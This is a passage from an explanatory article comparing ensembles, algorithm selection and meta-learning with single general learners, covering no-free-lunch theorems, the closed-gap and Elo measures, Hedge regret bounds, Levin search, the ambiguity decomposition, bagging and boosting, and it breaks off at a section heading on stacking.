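# Many specialised learning algorithms or one general learner: the evidence from ensembles, algorithm selection and meta-learning

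## What does it mean to combine learning algorithms, and what counts as a single general learner?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program works out a rule from examples, so that a programmer doesn't have to write the rule by hand. Given ten thousand past loans, each with the borrower's income, debts and eventual repayment or default, a learning algorithm returns a rule that predicts whether the next applicant will default. Researchers have invented many such algorithms, and they often return different rules from the same examples. Someone with a prediction problem can therefore look for a single algorithm good enough to use on everything, or build one. Alternatively, they can keep a collection of algorithms, and either choose from it to suit the problem or combine the predictions of its members. Researchers have long used theorems, competitions and large benchmarks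 to study which approach works better on ordinary problems, and whether the gain justifies the extra computing. The answer also bears on whether broadly capable AI systems will come from many specialised parts or from one learner that can handle whatever problem it is given.

### Learning from examples

A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes example data and returns a rule for making predictions, usually called a model. Most learning algorithms have hyperparameters, which are settings that the user fixes before training starts.

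Three kinds of model come up often. A decision tree sends each case through a chain of yes-or-no tests ("income below 30,000?") and predicts the typical outcome among the training examples that took the same path. Gradient-boosted trees are many small decision trees built in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers.

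Any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many rules, so every learning algorithm needs some way to prefer one over another, called its inductive bias. A 1995 survey by Gordon and desJardins starts from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the examples. Suppose an algorithm learns house prices from homes of up to 200 square metres and must then predict the price of a 300-square-metre home. Linear regression extends the straight line it fitted to the examples and predicts a higher price than any in the data. A decision tree groups the house with the largest ones in the data and predicts their average price. Both fit the examples well but make different assumptions about larger homes, and only sales of larger homes could show which assumption is right.

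A model overfits when it follows its training examples so closely that it learns their chance patterns along with the general ones. A decision tree with enough branches can give every past loan its own branch, make no mistakes on any of them, and still predict badly for the next applicant. So practitioners split their data. They run the learning algorithm on training data, compare candidate algorithms and settings on validation data that the algorithm has not seen, and leave test data unused until every choice is final. They need the test data because the candidate that does best on the validation data wins partly by luck. If they compare two hundred candidates, the best validation score will overstate how well the winner predicts new cases.

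A single validation split wastes data and gives a noisy estimate of error, and the usual remedy is cross-validation. *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard form, which splits the data into k equal parts and trains each algorithm k times, each time leaving out one part and measuring the error on it. The algorithm with the lowest average error is chosen. Careful benchmarks nest one such loop inside another. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of learning algorithms on tabular data, chooses settings with an inner loop of eight parts and measures the final error with an outer loop of three. It repeats the outer loop ten times for tables with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for larger ones, because chance affects results more when data are scarce.

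### Ways to use a collection

The most obvious way to choose among ten learning algorithms for a new table is to try them all by cross-validation and keep the best. With eight folds, that takes eighty training runs. Schaffer (1993), in *Selecting a Classification Method by Cross-Validation*, found that this can give higher average performance than any single method and lowers the risk of a very poor result. Schaffer also warned that cross-validation is itself a form of bias, and that whether it suits a problem depends on prior knowledge, just as the choice of a single method does.

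Results from earlier problems can replace most of those runs. In algorithm selection, a program measures features of the new problem that are quick to compute, such as the number of rows and columns or the share of missing values. It then uses the earlier results to choose the one algorithm likely to do best, and only that one has to run. Other methods still run several candidates. The simplest, described by Vanschoren (2018) in *Meta-Learning*, ranks the candidates by how they did on many earlier tasks, then tries them in that order on the new task until time runs out.

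The remaining plans use several algorithms to make the final prediction. An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained models into one, for instance by averaging them. Stacking trains another model on those predictions, so that it can learn when to rely on each model. Schaffer (1994), in *Cross-Validation, Stacking and Bi-Level Stacking*, credits stacking to David Wolpert and presents it as more general than choosing one method. Choosing one method is the special case in which the stacking model puts all its weight on one member.

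In some hard search problems, such as route planning or logical puzzles, the algorithms are solvers, and only the program that picks among them learns. When any correct solution will do, one can instead start every solver at once and stop when the first finishes. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) points out that running n solvers this way on parallel hardware is almost as fast as always picking the fastest one, but takes n times the computing. It proposes reserving the word "portfolio" for this arrangement. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) uses the word in a wider and more convenient sense, for any fixed collection of algorithms kept ready for new problems.

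### The general learner, and why the border is blurred

A general learner is a single learning procedure used on many kinds of problem with the same settings. A random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random variations of the data, is a modest example if its settings are left unchanged. Tabular foundation models are a more ambitious example. These neural networks are trained in advance on very many datasets, and then predict on a new table without further training.

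A collection of learning algorithms can also be described as a single learner, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Thornton and colleagues built their program, Auto-WEKA, around 39 classification algorithms from the open-source package WEKA. They treated the choice of algorithm as a top-level hyperparameter whose value determines which algorithm's settings are active. Auto-WEKA can therefore run one search through one space of settings. It takes in example data and produces a prediction rule, so it meets the definition of a learning algorithm. By Schaffer's argument, it also has its own inductive bias.

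Methods treated as single learners can also be combinations. WEKA lists the random forest as one algorithm, though it is an ensemble. In TabArena, Erickson and colleagues give most models one default configuration and 200 random ones, train each configuration eight times for cross-validation, and also report a weighted ensemble over the configurations. A leaderboard entry can therefore be one learner by name but rest on about 1,600 trained models for each split of the data.

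Whether a system counts as many algorithms or one therefore depends partly on where we draw its boundary. Even so, a collection has several inductive biases that differ by design, and it needs more resources on each new problem because somebody has to try, choose between or run its members. A general learner relies on one bias, and if that bias is broad, its makers have usually used a lot of resources beforehand to get it. We can test whether adding a different kind of algorithm to a good one lowers the error enough to justify the extra resources.

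### Two things called meta-learning

Meta-learning means using many earlier tasks to learn how to learn a new one. The term causes confusion because two research traditions use it for different methods, as Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*.

In the older tradition, meta-learning is algorithm selection. *An experimental survey and Perspective View on Meta-Learning for Automated Algorithms Selection* (2025) describes collecting records of the algorithm, settings and score from each past experiment, then training a meta-model to predict each algorithm's performance from the characteristics of a problem. This method learns which algorithm to choose without changing the algorithms themselves, and it assumes that similar problems suit similar algorithms.

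Meta-learning in the neural-network tradition changes the learner itself. Hospedales and colleagues describe two nested loops. The inner loop trains a model on one task, given a specification of how to learn, ω, which might be the network's initial weights, a training rule or the loss function. The outer loop adjusts ω so that the trained models do well on held-out data, averaged over many tasks.

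Some versions of meta-learning have no inner loop. In one toy example, a function takes a whole training set as its input and returns the weights of a linear regression. The researcher trains this function on many datasets until the weights it returns predict the held-out points well. A new dataset then needs one pass through the function and no fitting. In-context learning, in which a network learns a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters, is closely related.

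The older kind of meta-learning yields a better way to use a collection of algorithms, while the neural kind can yield a single general learner, so the two belong on opposite sides of the comparison despite sharing a name. Vanschoren does not count plain ensembles as meta-learning, because building several models for one task involves no experience of other tasks. The same is true of trying every algorithm by cross-validation. Both kinds of meta-learning can fail when the earlier tasks are few or unlike the new one, because what the system has learned about learning will not carry over. Hospedales and colleagues call this meta-overfitting.

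### Keeping score with a small table

The invented error rates below, in percent, illustrate how to compare a collection of algorithms with a single algorithm. They cover three algorithms and two selectors on four datasets.

| Dataset | A | B | C | Oracle selector | Imperfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 (A) | 10 (A) |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 (B) | 10 (B) |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 12 | 12 (C) | 30 (A) |
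| 4 | 20 | 29 | 24 | 20 (A) | 20 (A) |
| Mean | 20 | 21 | 24 | 13 | 17.5 |

The single best algorithm is the one with the best average score across all the datasets, here A with 20. It is the sensible choice without selection, so it is the baseline a selector has to beat. In practice we have to choose it using past problems, and it may not be the best on new ones. The oracle selector is hypothetical and always picks the best algorithm for each dataset, which gives a score of 13. No selector over these three algorithms can do better, but an ensemble can, because an average of several models' predictions may be more accurate than any one of them.

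C has the worst average by a clear margin, but removing it would raise the oracle's error from 13 to 16.25, while removing B would raise it only to 15.5. A collection gains most from algorithms that do well where the others fail, and an algorithm's average is a poor guide to whether it does.

The imperfect selector chooses correctly on three datasets out of four and takes A on the third, where C was far better. It scores 17.5. To judge such a result, Liu, Amadini and colleagues (2020), in *sunny-as2*, use the closed gap, the share of the distance between the single best algorithm and the oracle that a real selector covers:

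closed gap = (error of single best − error of selector) ÷ (error of single best − error of oracle)

For the table this gives (20 − 17.5) ÷ (20 − 13), or 36%. The figure is this low, despite three right choices out of four, because two of the three were A, which the baseline would have used anyway, and the one wrong choice performed far worse than the best algorithm. If the selector had instead made its mistake on the fourth dataset, taking C at 24 in place of A at 20, it would have closed 86% of the gap. Lindauer and colleagues point out that the choice hardly matters where all algorithms perform alike and matters a great deal where all but one do badly. The closed gap can also be negative because, as Liu and colleagues note, a selector may do worse than the single best algorithm, most easily when the gap was small to begin with.

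Published figures can differ in both the scale and the method of averaging. Lindauer and colleagues report the share of the gap that remains, so 0 is the oracle and 1 is the single best algorithm. On that scale the imperfect selector scores 0.64. One can add up the errors first and compute a single ratio, as above, or compute a ratio for each problem and then average. The first method gave 36% in our example, while the second gives 50%, because the selector closes the whole gap on dataset 2 and none of it on dataset 3. Datasets 1 and 4 are left out of this average because the single best algorithm already matches the oracle there, leaving no gap to close. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026), a study of route planning, reports both kinds of ratio. Its headline result, closing about 73% of the gap in route cost, uses the first method.

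### Elo ratings

Errors on different datasets often don't share a scale. A house-price error in euros and a loan-default error in percent have no sensible average. Many benchmarks therefore count wins, and summarise them with Elo, a rating system from chess. Each model gets a number such that the difference d between two ratings predicts how often the higher one wins:

expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

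An Elo lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, 200 points about 76%, and 400 points 91%, or ten wins per loss. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so Erickson and colleagues fix the scale in TabArena by setting a random forest with default settings to 1000. Ratings from benchmarks with different pools of models can't be compared directly.

Elo ratings don't reflect the size of a win. In the table above, A and B win two datasets each against one another, B and C do the same, and A beats C on three out of four. Ratings fitted to those results put A about 60 points above B and B about 60 above C, yet in mean error A leads B by one point and B leads C by three. C's remarkable 12 on the third dataset counts the same as a narrow win. A model with a large Elo lead wins reliably, but possibly by margins too small for users to notice.

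### Which problems count as everyday

In this comparison, everyday problems are those that organisations face in large numbers: predicting a column in a table, forecasting a series such as next month's sales, solving hard search problems like scheduling and routing, and answering questions put to language models. Most of the evidence on tables concerns medium-sized ones. TabArena's first version covers tables with 500 to 250,000 training rows that are independent of one another, so splitting them at random gives a fair test. Erickson and colleagues started with 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, after removing duplicates, tables that were really images, and data with no real predictive task. They left very small and very large tables, data that shift over time, and tasks such as anomaly detection for later work.

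The comparison excludes image recognition, speech recognition and robot control. It also excludes the setting of the no-free-lunch theorems, which is the set of all mathematically possible problems, most of them patternless.

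## Does theory rule out a single best learner?

Theory rules out a single best learner if every mathematically possible problem counts equally, and it then rules out a best portfolio for the same reason. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems. *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gives the best-known version for learning, which states that all learning algorithms predict unseen cases equally well when averaged over all possible problems. For yes-or-no labels, that average is 50% accuracy, the same as a coin toss. The argument relies on counting and can be followed using a very small problem.

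### Eight possible functions

Suppose a bank has three loan applicants, one each with a low, middle and high income, and each will either repay (1) or default (0). A function assigns a 0 or 1 to each applicant, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. The learner sees whether the low- and middle-income applicants repaid and must predict whether the high-income applicant will. One simple learner, the copy rule, predicts that the high-income applicant will do the same as the middle-income one.

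| Low | Middle | High | Equal weights | Unequal weights | Copy rule right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 20% | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 12.5% | 20% | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 12.5% | 5% | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 20% | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 5% | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 12.5% | 5% | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 12.5% | 5% | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 20% | yes |

If the low-income applicant defaulted and the middle-income one repaid, only the third and fourth rows fit, and they disagree about the high-income applicant. Any guess is right for exactly one of them, and the same holds for every other pair of labels the learner might see. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With n inputs, k possible labels and m examples seen, k^(n−m) functions still fit, and they split evenly over the k possible answers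 for any unseen input. More examples reduce the number of functions that fit, but the split stays even.

The unequal weights favour the four functions in which a richer applicant never does worse than a poorer one. After the same two observations, the fourth row is now four times as likely as the third, so predicting "repays" is right 80% of the time. Over all eight rows, the copy rule is right 65% of the time and its opposite 35%. Changing only how likely each problem is has broken the tie between the two rules.

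A second kind of theorem does not average over problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as follows: for every learner, there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. So no learner is unbeatable on every conceivable task, but this result is much weaker than it sounds. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) points out that no theorem rules out one common method always beating another on problems where learning is possible. For instance, guessing the more common class always beats guessing the rarer one.

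### The same result for search

In a search problem, a program looks for a good option instead of predicting labels. It tries options one at a time and gets a score for each, as when a courier firm looks for a short delivery route. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms, including random search, have the same average performance over all possible ways of assigning scores to a finite set of options. The table can illustrate this if we read its first three columns as routes and a 1 as a short route. Whatever order a program tries the routes in, after two tries it will have found a short one in exactly six of the eight rows.

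The theorem doesn't cover every kind of search used in practice. Wolpert and Macready count how many different options an algorithm tries, not how long it takes, so a solver that works through the same options faster scores no better. They also leave out methods such as branch and bound, which discards whole groups of options by evaluating partial solutions. The theorem also requires a finite set of options. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025), which uses the theorems to argue for designing algorithms for particular classes of problem, notes that they don't apply to continuous optimisation, where some algorithms are better on average.

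Wolpert and Macready knew that the problems people face are not evenly distributed. They describe an algorithm's average performance as its alignment with the distribution of problems it is applied to, and they attribute the success of algorithms for the travelling salesman problem to years of work on that alignment. But an uneven distribution does not guarantee that some search algorithms will do better than others on average. If each option's value is drawn independently from the same uneven distribution, the value of one option gives no information about the next, and all search algorithms still perform equally well on average. A similar result holds when performance is averaged over all possible distributions of problems, so it is not enough to know that the problems have some structure. Somebody has to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm.

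### Why the theorems don't favour portfolios

A program that picks an algorithm for each problem is itself a learning algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too. The theorem is therefore not an argument for keeping many algorithms and choosing among them, although Goldblum and colleagues describe that reading as a common intuition among practitioners. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, showed that positive performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally negative performance in others. This law also applies to a selector that uses cross-validation.

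The three loan applicants illustrate this. Suppose a portfolio contains two algorithms, the copy rule and its opposite. Cross-validation hides one of the two known labels and predicts it from the other. The copy rule passes if the two labels agree, and its opposite passes if they differ. The selector then applies whichever passed to the high-income applicant. The table shows how often each method is right under three weightings of the eight functions: equal, the unequal one above, and one that gives 20% to each of the four functions in which the applicants all behave alike or alternate, and 5% to each of the rest.

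| Method | Equal weights | Richer never worse | Alike or alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy rule | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Opposite rule | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Choice by cross-validation | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Choice by anti-cross-validation | 50% | 50% | 20% |

In the middle column, the selector does worse than the copy rule alone because it drops that good rule whenever the two known labels differ. In the last column, it reaches 80% although neither of its members does better than chance. The fourth method, anti-cross-validation, picks the candidate that did worst in the test. Wolpert showed that it ties with cross-validation on the uniform average. According to an abstract reprinted in Finadium's *“No Free Lunch” algos*, preferring cross-validation requires an assumption about how the candidate algorithms relate to the problems, and nobody has formalised that assumption.

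This limit also applies to selectors that learn from earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues treat the sequence of problems as one large learning task, in which the input is the problem's number and the "label" is its entire function, so the same counting applies. However many loan problems have been fully solved, the eight possible functions for the next one still occur equally often. Past success justifies a selector only if one assumes that future problems will resemble past ones. Similarly, *Odds Law* (2026) sketches a proof that, averaged uniformly over problems, systems that split work between solvers, take votes or check answers are no more reliable than the solvers inside them.

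Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) object to the sceptical conclusion people draw from this. They argue that many standard learning algorithms are not meant to work from data alone. The user also supplies a model, a set of assumptions about the problem, and the algorithm can be justified relative to that model. Cross-validation fits this description, since it can be a sound way of finding the best candidate without showing that any candidate is good. Goldblum and colleagues apply a standard bound to someone choosing among 100 million candidates with 20,000 validation examples. By their formula, the winner's validation error will be within about 2.4 percentage points of its true error, with 99% probability. (They print 3.4, which is the value for 10,000 examples.) The bound assumes that future cases come from the same source as the validation examples, and it holds even if all 100 million candidates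 are useless.

### Real problems have short descriptions

Goldblum and colleagues' main reply is that the uniform average does not describe the real world. To make this precise, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given piece of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. No procedure can compute the exact complexity of arbitrary data, but any successful compression gives an upper limit. Compressible data are rare: at most one string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. A uniform average over all datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, and the theorem's 50% is the expected result when there is nothing to learn.

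Their first experiment tests whether real labels look like such noise. A trained classifier gives each label a probability, and a standard coding method uses those probabilities to compress the labels. For most of the tabular datasets, the labels compressed with a small neural network took up much less space than the raw labels, even when the size of the network was included. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, did the same for two collections of photographs. Another of their experiments turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained a convolutional network on the pictures. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no meaningful relationship, yet the network still predicted well, and its preference for simple solutions accounted for most of its accuracy. The comparison was with chance, so it doesn't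 show that a convolutional network is a good choice for a table, let alone the best one.

Other experiments looked for the same preference in language models. Researchers generated number sequences from small arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence grew longer, and the largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more than the smallest did. GPT-2, an earlier model, produced simpler sequences than chance would even before training, when its weights were random. In later work, Ebtekar and colleagues describe networks trained only on the output of random programs, which learn to approximate an ideal simplicity-based predictor from the examples in their input.

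Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity can work on both small and large datasets. They tested this with GoogLeNet, a small image network that does well on small datasets, and a larger vision transformer that does better on ImageNet, a very large one. They trained both and averaged their outputs, with a penalty for relying on the transformer. The combination matched the better network at each dataset size. They call it a single learner, which is fair, but it is also an ensemble of two. The result therefore supports a broad inductive bias but doesn't show whether that bias should come from one algorithm or several.

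In later replies, researchers accept that real problems are unevenly distributed and look for a replacement for the uniform average. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) uses Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. The original theorem requires a uniform distribution, so it does not apply when the entropy is known to be low. A version for uneven distributions still holds for training sets of limited size.

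Ebtekar and colleagues question what "simple" means. Their example concerns functions on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. We see that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and want the value at 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these examples, including the obvious guess, f(x) = x, which gives 0, and x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), which gives 9. The cubic can be put in a family of just 361 functions, as many as there are straight lines, so the size of the family can't explain why we prefer the line. Simplicity depends on the language of description, and defending a language by its past success is the circular argument that the counting proof rules out. Ebtekar and colleagues propose preferring predictors that a short program could produce given all the information already available to us. They prove that an idealised learner with this preference loses only to rivals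 whose code already contains extra information about the data. No computer can run this learner, and they name several philosophers and mathematicians who dispute it as a standard. They also repeat an older result that for every predictor a computer can run, there is another, about as fast, that makes the opposite prediction with high confidence and can beat it by an unlimited margin on some sequence.

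### What theory promises to a combination

Some methods for combining learners guarantee that the combination will do nearly as well as its best member, however good or bad that member is. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, introduce one such guarantee with the example of a gambler who keeps losing at the races and lets a group of friends bet for him. He wants to divide his stake among them so that, by the end of the season, he has done almost as well as if he had given it all to the luckiest friend.

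Their algorithm, Hedge, starts by giving each of N experts an equal weight. In each round it divides the stake in proportion to the weights. It then sees every expert's loss, a number from 0 to 1, and updates:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

The learning rate η sets how much a loss reduces an expert's weight. For example, three experts might start with a third of the weight each, with η at 0.69. If the first has no loss and the other two each have a loss of 1, those two lose half their weight, and the shares of the total become 50%, 25% and 25%.

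The regret is Hedge's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. It has a limit because the weights keep a record. Every round that costs Hedge something also shrinks the total weight, but the total can never fall below the weight of the best expert, which shrinks only with that expert's own losses. Working this through for T rounds, *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) gives

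regret ≤ (ln N) ÷ η + η × T ÷ 8

A small η makes the first term large because Hedge is slow to find the good experts, and a large η makes the second term large because Hedge reacts too strongly to chance results. The best η makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of √((T/2) ln N). With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.061, each term is about 76, and the regret is at most 152, or 0.015 a round. Freund and Schapire's original bound, √(2T ln N) + ln N, gives about 308. The sharper bound matches the known lower limit for the worst case, so little can be gained without further assumptions. With 1,000 experts instead of 100, this bound rises only to about 186.

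The losses can follow any pattern, even one that an opponent chooses to hurt the gambler. Hedge's guarantee is consistent with no free lunch, because in a world of pure noise every expert scores 50% and Hedge scores about the same. In the terms used for selectors, Hedge is designed to match the single best algorithm, not the oracle selector. It also has to run all 100 experts in every round and learn the true outcome afterwards, which is reasonable for daily sales forecasts but doesn't help with a decision made only once.

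The guarantee is stronger for predictors that state probabilities and are scored by log loss. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the total loss of a weighted average of predictors never exceeds that of a member with starting weight w by more than log(1/w). With 100 equally weighted members, that limit is about 4.6 units (in natural logarithms), however long the sequence. The argument sets no limit on the number of members. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and on which Ebtekar and colleagues build their ideal learner, averages over all possible programs and gives shorter ones more weight. It is both the largest possible portfolio and the most general single learner anyone has defined.

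### Running every program at once

Search has a similar guarantee for running time. If k algorithms take equal turns on one processor, they need at most about k times as long as the fastest would alone. Suppose three solvers would take 2, 50 and 7 hours on a puzzle whose answer is easy to check. If they take turns, the first finishes after about 6 hours, when each has run for 2. If the next puzzle would take them 60, 1 and 40 hours, taking turns solves it in about 3. The two puzzles take about 9 hours in total, compared with 62 using only the first solver.

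The computer scientist Leonid Levin extended this idea in 1973 to every possible program. A program p that is l(p) bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the computer's time, and the search stops as soon as some program's output passes the check. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first printed in 1984, states that this kind of search is the fastest for any search problem, within a constant factor. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, states that the search takes at most 2^(l(p)) times the running time of p, including the time to check its answer, for whichever program p makes this bound smallest. Hutter also describes a simpler schedule, in which the first program runs on every second step, the second on every second step that remains, and so on (1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2,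 1, 4...).

Theorists can call Levin's search optimal because its slowdown factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem. But the factor is enormous in practice. For a program only 100 bits long, it can be as large as 2^100, or about 10^30. Hutter reduced the factor to 5 with a method that also searches for proofs that programs are correct and fast, but this adds a fixed amount of computing time that he calls "tremendous". A talk abstract from the University of Washington says that Levin's search involves no learning and isn't viable in practice, though Hutter reports that careful versions have had some successful applications.

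*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) looks for the missing learning in language models, which can represent a probability distribution over programs. It studies Levin's guarantees with such a model in place of the universal computer. If a search gives each program time in proportion to the probability the model assigns it, finding a program with probability one in a thousand takes 1,000 times as long as running it, whatever its length. But a model can give useful programs a high probability only if it has learned which ones tend to be useful, and that depends on the problems it trained on.

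The simpler guarantees are also useful only for some distributions of problems. Turn-taking among k solvers on one processor beats the single best solver only if the single best solver takes, on average, more than about k times as long as the oracle selector. Hedge is worth running when nobody can tell in advance which expert will be best and the experts' losses differ by more than Hedge's regret. Both conditions depend on the problems people actually have, so the only way to check them is to run the algorithms on those problems.

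## Why can an average of models beat every one of them?

Hedge does nearly as well as the best model in a collection, but an average of several models can beat every one of them. When models make different errors, one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. If two models predict 8 and 12 when the truth is 10, each is off by 2, but their average is correct. For squared error, a short formula gives the exact size of the gain and shows why some collections gain almost nothing.

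### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the formula for groups of neural networks, but it holds for predictors of any kind. Suppose the truth is y, the N members predict q₁, q₂ and so on, and their average is q̄. Each member's error splits into its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

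qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y)

Now square both sides and average over the members. This leaves the two squared brackets plus a cross term, which is twice the product of the brackets. The second bracket is the same for every member, and the first averages to zero because deviations from a mean always cancel. The cross term therefore disappears, and rearranging gives

(q̄ − y)² = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − y)² − (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − q̄)²

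The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the ensemble's prediction, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. For example, suppose the true value is 10 and the members predict 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The ensemble predicts the mean, 11, and the members' squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 7 − 6 = 1, which matches (11 − 10)².

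Because the ambiguity is never negative, the squared error of the averaged prediction is never higher than the mean squared error of the members. It can easily be higher than that of the best member. In the example, the average only ties with the model that predicted 11. If the predictions had been 10, 14 and 15, the average would have been 13, with a squared error of 9, although one member would have been exactly right.

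Models should be compared over many cases, because a model that is right on one may be wrong on the next. Suppose two models have mean squared errors E₁ and E₂, where E₁ is the lower, and let C be the average product of their errors. An equal average of the two has a mean squared error of (E₁ + E₂ + 2C) ÷ 4, which is lower than E₁ whenever E₂ + 2C is less than 3E₁. If the errors are unrelated, C is about zero, and the second model helps even if its mean squared error is almost three times E₁. But if the models mostly go wrong in the same places, averaging can make the result worse. For example, if E₁ is 1, E₂ is 1.5 and C is 1, the average has a mean squared error of 1.125, so the first model alone is better.

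The ambiguity depends only on the predictions, so one can measure it without knowing the true answers. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to decide which examples to label. They trained five networks to reproduce a square wave, and chose each new training example by taking the one on which the networks disagreed most from 800 random inputs. The ensemble learned the wave with clearly less error than one trained on randomly chosen examples. When the members disagree widely, their average error must be large, but it can also be large when they agree, because they may all be wrong in the same way.

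### Other ways of scoring predictions

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that this formula applies only to squared error and an arithmetic average, although people often cite it to explain why all ensembles work. They extend it to many other measures of error, provided that the combined prediction is the one closest, on average, to the members' predictions by the same measure.

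Log loss scores a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer, and the matching way to combine models is a geometric mean. Suppose one model gives a borrower a 90% chance of repaying and another gives 50%. Multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, taking square roots and rescaling gives 75%. If the borrower repays, the two models' average loss is 0.399 and the ensemble's is 0.288. If the borrower defaults, the losses are 1.498 and 1.386. The ensemble's loss is lower by about 0.112 either way, so here too we can calculate the gain before knowing the outcome.

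When a majority vote is scored by the share of correct answers, the gain from combining classifiers can't be calculated from their predictions alone. Suppose three classifiers each judge three loan applicants. If each classifier is wrong about a different applicant, the majority is right about all three. If each is right about a different applicant and wrong about the other two, the majority is wrong about all three. The votes split two to one on every applicant in both cases, but voting helps in the first and hurts in the second. Wood and colleagues prove that, for this measure, the same limit applies to every rule for combining predictions.

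They also argue against making members as different as possible. They divide an ensemble's expected error into unpredictable noise, plus the members' average bias, plus their average variance, minus their diversity, which is the expected ambiguity. Bias here means the error in an algorithm's typical prediction across all the training sets it might have received (a different sense from inductive bias). Variance is how much its predictions change from one training set to another. In a test on images of handwritten digits, ensembles of small neural networks were more diverse than ensembles of larger ones but did worse, because their members were much weaker.

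### Bagging and boosting

A simple way to get different models is to train one algorithm on different data. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced a method that draws random samples from the training table. Each sample has as many rows as the table, but the method draws them with replacement, so some rows appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. It trains a decision tree on each sample, using 50 samples in Breiman's classification tests. It then combines the trees' predictions by voting for categories or averaging for numbers.

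Bagging lowered the error of a single tree on all eleven classification datasets Breiman tried, by 6% to 77%. One dataset was simulated, so he knew that the lowest possible error was 14%. On that dataset, bagging cut the error from 29.1% to 19.3%, removing about two-thirds of the avoidable error. On a diabetes dataset the error fell only from 25.3% to 23.9%, and Breiman suspected that little of the remaining error was avoidable.

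Bagging works only for unstable algorithms, where a small change to the data can produce a very different model. Decision trees are unstable because changing a few rows can alter an early yes-or-no test and everything below it. Nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar training examples, barely change from sample to sample. Breiman found that bagging can slightly harm stable methods, because each sample is an imperfect copy of the data and the models differ too little for averaging to make up for that.

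Boosting trains its models in sequence. Freund and Schapire presented AdaBoost, an early and influential version, in the same paper as Hedge. Suppose a program has ten past loans, each with a weight of 0.1, and its first small tree misclassifies three of them, for a weighted error of 0.3. AdaBoost multiplies the weights of the seven correctly classified loans by 0.3 ÷ 0.7 and rescales all the weights to add up to 1, so each misclassified loan now has a weight of 0.167 and each of the others 0.071. The three misclassified loans now have half the total weight, so a second tree that repeated the first would do no better than a coin toss, and the next tree has to get something else right. At the end, AdaBoost combines the trees in a weighted vote in which more accurate trees count for more. The first tree's vote has a weight of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85.

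Bagging and boosting lower error in different ways. When Wood and colleagues added more bagged trees to an ensemble, the members' average bias and variance stayed constant, and all the improvement came from diversity. With boosting, all three quantities changed, because later trees specialise in the cases that earlier ones got wrong. Both methods repeat a single algorithm, however, so they are closer to a single learner than to a portfolio. Averaging straight lines fitted to different samples, for example, gives another straight line. Krogh and Vedelsby suggested mixing completely different kinds of predictor to increase disagreement, which requires a way to weight them.

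### Stacking and greedy selection

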